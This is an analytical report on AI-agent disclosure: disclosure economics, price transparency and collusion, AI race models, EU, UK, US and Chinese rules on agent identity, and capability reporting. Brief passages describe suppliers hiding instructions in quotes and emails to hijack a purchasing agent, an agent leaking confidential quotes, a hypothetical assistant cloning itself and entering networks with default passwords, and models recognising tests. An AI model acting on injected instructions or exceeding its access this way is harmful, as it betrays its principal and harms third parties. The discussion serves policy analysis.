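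Firms can also withhold poor results when buyers cannot tell whether they have any results to disclose, as Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of all vendors have never tested their agents for a given fault and cannot prove that they have not. A vendor with a poor result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. If results across all vendors would be spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold for disclosure, *t*, equals the average quality of all silent vendors, tested or not. Solving *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0 gives a threshold of about 0.41, below which vendors who have tested will hide their results. Requiring vendors to test could change this, even without requiring them to publish. Buyers would know that every silent vendor had a result, and unravelling could start again if disclosure cost vendors little.

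Managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour.

### Why harm to outsiders can justify a mandate

Unravelling leads firms to disclose only the information that buyers care about. Suppose a purchasing agent sometimes forwards one supplier's confidential quote to another. The manufacturer using the agent may not mind, and may even get lower prices as a result. It will not pay less for an agent whose vendor is silent about the problem, so the vendor has no reason to disclose it. The suppliers would like to know, but they are not the vendor's customers.

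The vendor of quality 0.15 illustrates the argument for a mandate. Disclosure would raise its price from 0.1 to 0.15 but cost it 0.1, so it does not disclose. If disclosure would also let suppliers avoid losses of 0.2, society would gain 0.2 and lose at most 0.1, because the higher price only moves money from buyer to vendor. A law that forced the vendor to disclose would then be worthwhile, even in a market where 80 percent of vendors already disclose voluntarily. If disclosure would save suppliers only 0.05, the law would probably do more harm than good.

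In practice, legislatures don't have these numbers, and the firm that knows most about the cost of disclosure has a reason to exaggerate it. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that courts and regulators should not accept claims of trade secrecy at face value, because firms can also use secrecy to hide bias or poor decisions. They would weigh the cost of disclosure against its benefits to both society and the firm. Disclosure may let competitors copy an invention without paying for the research, which discourages future inventors, but it may also let competitors improve on the invention. They think disclosure can often be limited to particular information and audiences, which would reduce the harm from copying.

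### What a supplier gains from learning the buyer's limit

Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent is buying a valve worth $100 to the manufacturer. Only one supplier makes it, at a cost of $60. A sale at any price in between leaves both sides better off, with a combined gain of $40. Neither side knows the other's figure. After haggling, they agree on $80, so each gains $20.

If the supplier learns about the $100, it can refuse to sell for less than $99. If the agent believes the refusal, it does better to accept than to go without the valve. The manufacturer's gain then falls from $20 to $1 per valve, a loss of $95,000 a quarter on 5,000 valves.

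The supplier gains exactly what the manufacturer loses, so the sale still creates $40. Society loses when the prospect of a higher price discourages the manufacturer from investing beforehand. Suppose the valve is worth $100 only because the manufacturer redesigned its pumps, at a cost of $15 per valve. The manufacturer makes $5 per valve at a price of $80 but loses $14 at $99. If it expected suppliers to discover its limit, it would not redesign the pumps, much as Kronman's mining company would not survey land if it had to share the results with the farmer.

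The loss also depends on the manufacturer's alternatives and on what the agent knows about the supplier. If another firm sells an equivalent valve for $85, the supplier cannot charge much more than that, and the leak costs the manufacturer about $5 per valve. If the agent also learns that the supplier's cost is $60, the two sides may well settle at $80 again. A law that exposed only buyers' limits would therefore tend to move money from buyers to sellers, especially where sellers have few competitors.

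In theory, unravelling could expose the agent's limit without any law. A buyer who values the valve at only $70 would like to prove it, because the supplier would then have to charge less than $70 to make a sale. The supplier would then suspect that silent buyers could pay more. But a price limit is much harder to prove than the number of apples in a box, because the manufacturer can write any number into its agent's instructions and replace it an hour later.

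If the manufacturer discloses the $100 figure only to a regulator, the supplier learns nothing new and the price stays at $80. The manufacturer still pays to prepare the report and bears some risk that the figure will leak. If there is a 1 percent chance that it reaches the supplier, the expected loss is 19 cents per valve, compared with $19 if the manufacturer had to publish it.

### How published prices can help sellers

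Publishing prices can hurt customers as well as firms. In the early 1990s, Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices but gave individual customers confidential discounts, often of more than a quarter. Denmark's Competition Council thought customers would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual prices from 18 production sites and publish them by firm. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997) that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

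Their explanation goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1964 that sellers can keep prices high together only if they can catch each other cheating. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a quarter while both charge a high price. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 18 a quarter until its rival finds out, and then both cut prices and earn 4 a quarter. Over eight quarters, a firm that keeps its price high earns 80. A firm that undercuts earns more than that, 4 × 18 + 4 × 4 = 88, if its discounts stay hidden for four quarters. If the government publishes everyone's prices after one quarter, it earns only 18 + 7 × 4 = 46, so the two firms can keep prices high without speaking to each other.

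The timing in Aarhus fits this account. The Council released its first figures, for January 1994, on April 8, and the April figures on July 5. Between April and July, prices at the four plants that Albaek and colleagues studied rose by 20 to 25 percent. The plants' prices had varied by up to 30 percent around their average, but by the end of the study period they varied by only 2 to 4 percent, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

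Construction was recovering at the time, which might have raised prices anyway, but concrete output in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. Plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when output was more than 50 percent higher. Cement, the main ingredient by cost, had become cheaper. The study is weakened by the lack of a comparison, because Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the Council did not publish them. They cannot rule out another cause, though it is hard to think of one that would make two large producers about two kilometres apart raise their prices together by 25 percent. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996.

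AI agents can watch rivals' prices constantly and respond within seconds, so competition authorities now worry that similar effects could arise without government help. In March, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a blog post, *AI and collusion* (2026), alongside other work on the subject. In another paper, described by the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the CMA warns of "agentic collusion", where the pricing agents of several businesses weaken competition between them. On March 2 it began investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI and competition law*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the CMA recognised that algorithms can intensify competition and lower costs, but warned that they can also make firms less uncertain about what their rivals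 will do.

These are suspicions so far. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the European Commission has several investigations into algorithmic pricing but has made no infringement decisions. Still, a law that required hotels to publish their pricing agents' instructions could give competitors the kind of information that worries the authorities. If one hotel's agent were instructed to match any price cut within a minute, a rival that read the instructions would see little point in cutting its own price. A competition authority could use the same instructions to decide whether to investigate. The risk to competition is greatest where there are few sellers, as in the Danish concrete market, where a typical builder could buy from fewer than five plants.

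### How knowledge of rivals can make a race more dangerous

Companies that race to develop a powerful technology may neglect safety, and information about competitors can make this worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, capability matters more to the outcome than reducing safety.

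If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *d* raises a team's chance by *d*/2, and winning instead of losing is worth *s*. But the cut also adds *d* to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, *s* × *d*/2, cannot exceed the loss, *d*/2, because *s* is at most 1, so both teams choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

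If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader worries about how close its rival is. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4. If it chose full safety, the second team would cut its own safety below 0.6 and win, since losing is worth nothing to it. The leader can be sure of winning only by cutting its safety to 0.4, because then the second team could not overtake it even with no precautions. The leader then wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

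Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and maximum capability | Neither team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first case, each step towards openness adds risk. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but when all capabilities are public, even two strong teams take large risks if they are closely matched. In the second case, it is still safest for teams to know nobody's capability, including their own, but knowing every team's capability is safer than knowing only their own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when both enmity and the importance of capability are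 low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They also note that secrecy can prevent the trust teams need to agree on a slower race.

Later models qualify the result. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that teams have less reason to take risks when they learn that the gap between them and their rivals is wide, and more when they learn that the race is close. The Anh Han and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, treat the race as a series of rounds. Each round has a small payoff, which a team loses if others catch it neglecting safety in that round. Information about a team's precautions can therefore discourage recklessness, even if information about its capabilities encourages it.

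AI developers can test each other's released models, so complete ignorance of their rivals is unrealistic. They know less about the models that rivals use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers reveal more about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It acknowledges that more openness about AI research could intensify racing, but considers the risk minimal because regulators and other outsiders could oversee developers more effectively. This argument is more convincing for confidential reports than for published ones, because competitors learn nothing from a report that only the regulator sees.

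In the model, a regulator could also use such reports to enforce a minimum safety level. If it required a level of at least 0.9 from both teams in the example, the second team could no longer overtake a leader that chose full safety. The leader would therefore choose full safety and still win, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero. The regulator would have to know each team's precautions, but neither team would need to know anything about the other.

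## Disclosing that an AI agent is acting and who is responsible for it

The least demanding transparency obligation is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI agent. A supplier who knows that the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent is an AI still does not know its price limit, so the proprietary cost of disclosure is usually small. The cost rises if the agent must also reveal whom it works for, because a supplier may charge a large manufacturer more. It can also rise when the agent must identify itself as an AI to a website, since some websites refuse to serve AI agents.

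### Telling people that an AI agent is present

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design the systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The purchasing agent's provider is the software vendor, unless the manufacturer built the agent itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

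The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the disclosure duty to agents that negotiate, make purchases or handle correspondence. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the vendor cannot predict whether the agent will deal with people, the vendor must instruct it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

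The duty to name the principal goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which mentions only the presence of an AI. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a vendor could argue in court that a simple AI notice is enough. If the Commission is right, a principal has less privacy when using an AI agent than when using a human buyer, who can usually conceal the principal's identity. The Commission reasons that people should know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. But the duty falls on the vendor, which has to rely on each customer to enter its name correctly.

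Whether a supplier gets a notice depends partly on the agent's level of autonomy. If an employee asks the agent to draft an email, checks the draft and sends it, the supplier is dealing with the employee and Article 50 requires no notice. If the agent sends the email itself, the supplier must get a notice, even if an employee could have stepped in. The duty does not cover background exchanges between AI systems when the results are not meant for people. If the manufacturer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent and no person reads the messages, Article 50 probably does not apply.

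One prominent notice, such as an AI label at the top of an email, is usually enough if it appears before the first contact. A line in the terms and conditions or a vague word like "assistant" is not enough. The agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. It should repeat the notice in riskier settings, such as financial advice or long conversations with children. Providers can omit the notice if the presence of an AI is obvious, but Mishcon de Reya reports that the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left".

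In Britain, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) derives a narrower duty from general consumer law. Businesses should tell customers that they are dealing with an AI if this might affect their decisions. A business is as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent, and can face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The guidance concerns consumers, so it would not help the pump manufacturer's suppliers.

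The British test also requires more judgment. Someone asking about opening hours may not care who answers, but someone disputing a refund might. The European rule mostly avoids this question but leads to more notices, and the Commission warns that people may stop noticing them.

The manufacturer would do better to protect its agent against hidden instructions than to pass it off as a person. A supplier who is told that it is dealing with an AI might hide instructions in a quote, hoping the agent will obey them. But hidden text is so easy to add that a dishonest supplier could put it in every quote anyway.

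### How a website recognises an agent

Programs that visit websites usually send a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. An AI agent can identify itself this way, but any program can send any text, so a fraudster's agent could identify itself as a reputable vendor's.

Digital signatures make this kind of impersonation much harder. Under a method called Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare helped to develop, a signed request works roughly as follows:

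1. The vendor creates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from a supplier's website, it uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers details such as the supplier's web address, the current time and the time at which the signature expires.
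3. The agent sends the signature with the request and says where to find the public key.
4. The supplier's website fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature. If someone has changed the signed details, the check fails.
5. The website also rejects a signature that has expired or that names a different website, so a thief who copies an old request gains little.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the vendor's private key, but not which of the vendor's customers the agent is working for. A missing signature does not show that the visitor is human.

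A fuller agent identifier could name the particular agent, its developer and its deployer, and state what the agent may do and until when. It could also name the principal, or contain a code that lets an authority find the principal later. The European Commission suggests that digital wallets, which store official electronic certificates, could hold proof of an agent's identity and authority.

Sub-agents make it harder to identify who is responsible for an agent's actions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies consult other companies' agents, and together they route the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the route.

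To prevent such confusion, Arbel and colleagues would have the main agent give each sub-agent a token, a signed statement of what the sub-agent may do. The pump manufacturer's agent could issue a token allowing a sub-agent to spend up to $20,000 on motor controllers until Friday. The supplier's software would check the signature before accepting an order. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the signatures from the sub-agent's token back to the main agent's key, and from there to the owner.

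Tokens help only where someone checks them. In the story about the slow connection, the agents got onto other people's networks by entering default passwords, and a router that accepts a default password would not require a token. Investigators would then need other evidence, such as the assistant's activity log.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first major American lawsuit over an agent that did not identify itself concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser then communicates with the shop. Amazon complained that it could not tell the assistant's activity from a human customer's.

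Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Amazon's terms of service require agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, by the law firm Cooley. Comet's assistant also worked inside customers' password-protected accounts. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

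On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that customers' permission was probably not enough, because Amazon had refused to give its own. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the customer data its agents had collected there. Perplexity appealed the next day. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reported by April 2 that the court had put the injunction on hold.

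Perplexity told the appeal court that the assistant behaved no differently from a person using a browser. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant its instructions, so the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the judges noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for an AI agent.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction against Perplexity. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They regarded the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser.

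Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes Amazon's claim of harm, which was that the assistant might not choose the best price or product for a customer. The court also considered this claim weak and abstract, and found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing.

The decision is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote. Courts might rule differently on an agent that has more autonomy, or one that contacts a shop directly from its developer's servers. The case has returned to the trial court, which has not yet reached a final judgment.

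The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a website can require agents to identify themselves. It left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, and such claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit found that this was probably not hacking, but a trial court later held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ eventually agreed to $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. A contract claim may be more awkward for Amazon because few retailers want to sue their customers, and if the customer is the one visiting the store, the customer may also be the one breaking its terms.

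Laws requiring AI notices might not help Amazon either. Article 50 protects people, and California's 2019 law against deceptive bots concerns bots that mislead people. An agent might therefore have to identify itself to a company's salesperson but not to the company's automated checkout page.

### Proposals to register agents

Governments have mostly begun with voluntary standards. In January 2026, Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI that recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on standards for AI agents, including ways to identify them and confirm what they are allowed to do. Neither creates a public register. Singapore's approach would help the pump manufacturer track its own sub-agents, but a supplier would see those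 records only if the manufacturer chose to share them.

China is moving closer to a central register. On June 26, its standards agency announced seven guidance documents on how agents connect to each other, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Under this guidance, registration providers would give each agent a unique code, and others could look up its declared capabilities in a register. The register would help a supplier check that it is dealing with a purchasing agent, but it could also show competitors which tasks the manufacturer has automated. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes a separate policy under which high-risk sectors, such as healthcare, must file information with the government, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves.

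Arbel and colleagues would register companies instead of individual agents, so courts would not have to decide whether multiple copies of a model count as one agent or several. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. A public register would list its owners and the public keys of the agents that manage it. The law would treat everything signed with the A-corp's key as the A-corp's own act, so the company could not blame a rogue sub-agent.

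Arbel and colleagues also hope A-corps will influence how agents behave. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a court could take these from an A-corp that caused harm. The agents in charge would then have a reason to obey the law and choose their sub-agents carefully. This is speculative because it assumes agents will plan far enough ahead to protect the company's assets, though tracing an A-corp to its owners does not depend on that assumption.

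A supplier might know who owned an A-corp and still go unpaid, because the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues expect suppliers to avoid A-corps with too little money, and courts to hold owners personally liable in some cases, such as fraud. But a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot choose which A-corp to deal with, and a money launderer may prefer an anonymous one. For reasons like these, Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

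The credential would not have to reveal the principal's identity to a supplier. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a payment card, which a shop can check without learning everything the bank knows about the customer. But they also want the A-corp's ownership to be public, so a supplier could use the company's number on the credential to look up the owner. The manufacturer would have a cardholder's privacy only if the register hid owners from ordinary users.

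The register could also show what each agent may do, for example that it can commit its A-corp to at most $10,000. This would protect suppliers from unauthorised orders, but it would also publish the purchasing agent's $100,000 approval threshold, which suppliers could exploit.

The register might instead answer only yes or no when a supplier asks about a particular amount, but a supplier could still find the threshold by asking repeatedly. If the threshold is a multiple of $1,000 and no more than $256,000, there are 256 possibilities, and eight questions are enough because each well-chosen question halves them. A zero-knowledge proof, which confirms a claim without revealing the facts behind it, has the same weakness if a supplier can demand one for any amount. A better rule would be to check only orders the agent has already signed.

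### Splitting an agent's identity between two agencies

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system designed to give suppliers proof that someone is responsible for an agent without telling them who. He, Shan and colleagues include the system's architect and staff of state bodies involved in running it, so they are not neutral, although they discuss its faults at length. They planned to launch it to the public in the third quarter of 2026.

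A person who wants to register an agent first proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face scan. The ministry sends a reference number to another government body, the State Information Center, without revealing her name. She then registers the agent's public key with the center, which issues a credential confirming that a verified person is behind the agent. When a service asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to provide it, and the service keeps a record.

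He and colleagues call this split-knowledge binding, because each agency has only part of the information needed to identify the principal:

| Who | Knows the agent | Knows the reference number | Knows the person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier or website | Yes | No | No |
| State Information Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ministry of Public Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal authority, after orders to both agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

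If the agent defrauds a supplier, a legal authority can order the center to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name. The supplier cannot do this itself and has to persuade the authorities to investigate, which may be difficult if the loss is small.

The design protects commercial secrets well in one respect, because suppliers and websites never receive a name they could sell or leak, and a hacker who breaks into one agency gets only half of the link. For companies, a different agency checks identity against business registrations, which are mostly public. The pump manufacturer's existence is therefore public, but its role as the buyer behind a particular order might be secret. The European Commission, however, wants agents to name their principals to the people they deal with. An agent that used the Chinese system to stay anonymous could not follow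 that guidance when negotiating with a German salesperson.

The system offers much less protection from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and nothing technical stops an official from ordering both to disclose what they know. The agencies would not notify the person concerned. Each could log its own step, but anyone who could combine the two logs to check for abuse could also use them to identify people. He and colleagues acknowledge all of this.

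Cryptography could provide a stronger safeguard, for example by requiring three out of five bodies to contribute parts of a key before anyone could recover a name. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but point out that the state would probably appoint all five bodies. Another option is a digital wallet that lets users decide what to reveal, though a fraudster would reveal nothing.

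They suggest using the split system where companies are the main threat to privacy, and user-controlled wallets where the state is. They advise against state-held identities wherever courts cannot restrain the authorities, but do not assess whether China's courts can, which is the most important question about the system they helped to build.

Even a lawful search may lead to the wrong person. Someone could pay a stranger to pass the face scan, then use that one scan to register any number of agents. Sub-agents can also share their parent's key, so that the records show which group of agents acted but not which member. This matters little to a supplier seeking compensation, because the whole group has the same principal, but it matters more to an engineer trying to find the faulty sub-agent.

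### Tracking, exclusion and control of the register

An agent that uses the same identifier everywhere is easy to track. If the purchasing agent asks five suppliers for quotes, they can compare records and see which of their rivals it approached, even if none of them knows whom it represents. In a market with few sellers, this could help them keep prices high, as published prices seem to have done for Danish concrete producers. The orders may also identify the manufacturer. He et al. warn that an agent trading a single firm's inventory can reveal its principal through its behaviour alone.

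The agent could avoid this by using a different identifier with each supplier. But it could not then carry a good reputation from one supplier to the next, and a supplier it had cheated could not warn the others. The operator of a register could link the identifiers when a court ordered it, but could also use the register to track the agent. In the Chinese system, the State Information Center can already link all of one person's agents because they share a reference number.

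A stolen private key is more dangerous than a leaked name, because the thief can place orders that appear to come from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer operated through an A-corp, the A-corp would probably bear the loss, because the law would treat anything signed with its key as its own act. Low spending limits and credentials that expire quickly would reduce the damage.

Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block. Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) summarises Perplexity's argument that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals. Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant, so the suspicion is reasonable, although retailers may also have good reasons to refuse agents that make mistakes or overload their websites. If websites detect and block 30 percent of the agents that hide, an agent that cares only about access will identify itself only if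 websites admit more than 70 percent of the agents that identify themselves. If they admit fewer, honest agents would lose business to those that hide.

A law could require agents to identify themselves and forbid large platforms from rejecting them merely for being AI. This would restrict a retailer's freedom to choose whom it deals with, which is easier to justify for a dominant marketplace than for a small supplier. Platforms could still block agents that commit fraud or make far too many requests. Without some protection against rejection, a duty to identify would mostly strengthen the platforms that already control access to customers.

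The organisation that issues or checks identifiers would also gain power. Companies that filter traffic for many websites could shut out an agent by refusing to recognise its key. In the Chinese system, authorised government agencies can ask the State Information Center to block a person's agents without learning the person's name. Research by He and colleagues has not established which agencies may do this or how the person could appeal. A manufacturer that depended on such a credential to buy parts might have to stop production if an appeal took a month.

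## Disclosing what an AI system can do

A supplier may know that it is dealing with the pump manufacturer's purchasing agent but not whether the agent can read a technical drawing or spot a forged invoice. The manufacturer may not know either. Developers answer some of these questions in system cards, which are published reports on a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards. California and the European Union now require some of this information for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws mainly address whether a model could contribute to a disaster. The American laws do not cover a software vendor that only builds an agent on another company's model.

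### What a capability disclosure contains

A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the testers got it. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a test network each time it tries. Over 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A developer could truthfully report either figure, but an attacker who can keep trying cares about the second.

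Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They can allow more attempts or more time, write better prompts, supply tools or give the model extra training. Developers have a reason to put less effort into elicitation if they want a model to look safe, and more if they want to impress customers. A capability disclosure should therefore describe the elicitation as well as the tests.

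The disclosure should also compare the results with the developer's danger thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers mostly choose their own thresholds, so a model may stay below one because it is harmless or because the developer set the threshold high. Readers can tell which only if the developer also publishes the threshold.

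Tests also have limits. If the purchasing agent places an unauthorised order in 5 percent of trials, it still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 60 trials without placing one. The developer should say how many trials it ran and whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

The last element is the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Test results with the safeguards off show what someone who stole the model could do with it, while results with them on show what an ordinary customer could do. A system card that gives only one set of results leaves out one of these risks.

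### Why a model's results do not describe an agent

The pump manufacturer's vendor chose the tools and memory for its purchasing agent but did not train the model inside it. The tools and memory can matter more than a better model. If an order takes 100 steps and the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will complete only 37 percent of orders without a mistake. If the vendor adds a program that catches and corrects nine mistakes in ten, the figure rises to 90 percent, although the model's own test results stay the same.

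Memory can make an agent more capable and easier to attack. An agent that remembers a supplier's past offers will recognise a bluff, but it may also remember a malicious instruction from an email and act on it weeks later. Permissions determine how much damage a mistake does. If the agent can only draft orders, an employee may catch a bad one before it is signed, whereas an agent that can sign orders of up to $100,000 can commit the company to a bad one before an employee sees it.

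Somebody therefore has to test the complete agent, but the vendor cannot test every version of it. Ten optional tools already make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. As a reasonable compromise, the vendor could test a typical setup for reliability and the most permissive one for danger, and state exactly which model, tools and permissions it used. The manufacturer would then know when its own setup differed enough to need new tests.

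### California's framework and release report

California's SB 53 became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It succeeded a more demanding bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenues above $500 million.

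A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside testers and secures unreleased models against theft. It must follow the framework and review it every year. The developer, rather than the state, sets the thresholds and can raise them. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

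Every frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basics such as the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet these requirements by including all the required information in a system card.

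The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The pump manufacturer can therefore learn about these risks from the report, but perhaps not about ordinary errors, such as how often the model misreads a quote.

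SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. Grossman's argument that buyers will distrust silence assumes that sellers cannot lie, so a developer's silence about a weapons test is more informative if a false denial would break the law.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Because developers have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The report acknowledges that California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and needs better ways to evaluate models. If a framework says only that the developer will "test appropriately", no one can verify much.

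### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely follows California's law in many respects. Developers will also have to file disclosures, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act. The department could use this power to demand more specific information than California does, so the main difference between the two laws may emerge later.

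Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet the framework and audit requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says the yearly audit by an independent third party goes beyond what California and New York require. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised without assessing whether those were the right tests.

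Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard because they are so similar. That seems likely, since a developer that sells the same model nationwide gains little from writing a separate report for each state.

### Europe's separate reports for customers and regulators

The European Union's AI Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, specifies who gets which information more clearly than the American laws do. The public gets a summary of the training data. Companies that build AI systems on a model get documentation of its capabilities and limitations, although the developer can protect its trade secrets. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can ask for technical documentation that includes test results and training methods.

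Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulating attacks, and reduce any serious risks they find. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models (DLA Piper, 2025).

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risk. They also agree to test each model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have in use. This makes testing a model more like testing an agent, but the two still differ because the developer does not know what the pump manufacturer will connect to its agent.

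| Law | The public | Companies that build on the model | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Framework; report at each release | No separate right | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Apparently no separate right | Disclosure filings; safety incidents; anything further that the rules require |
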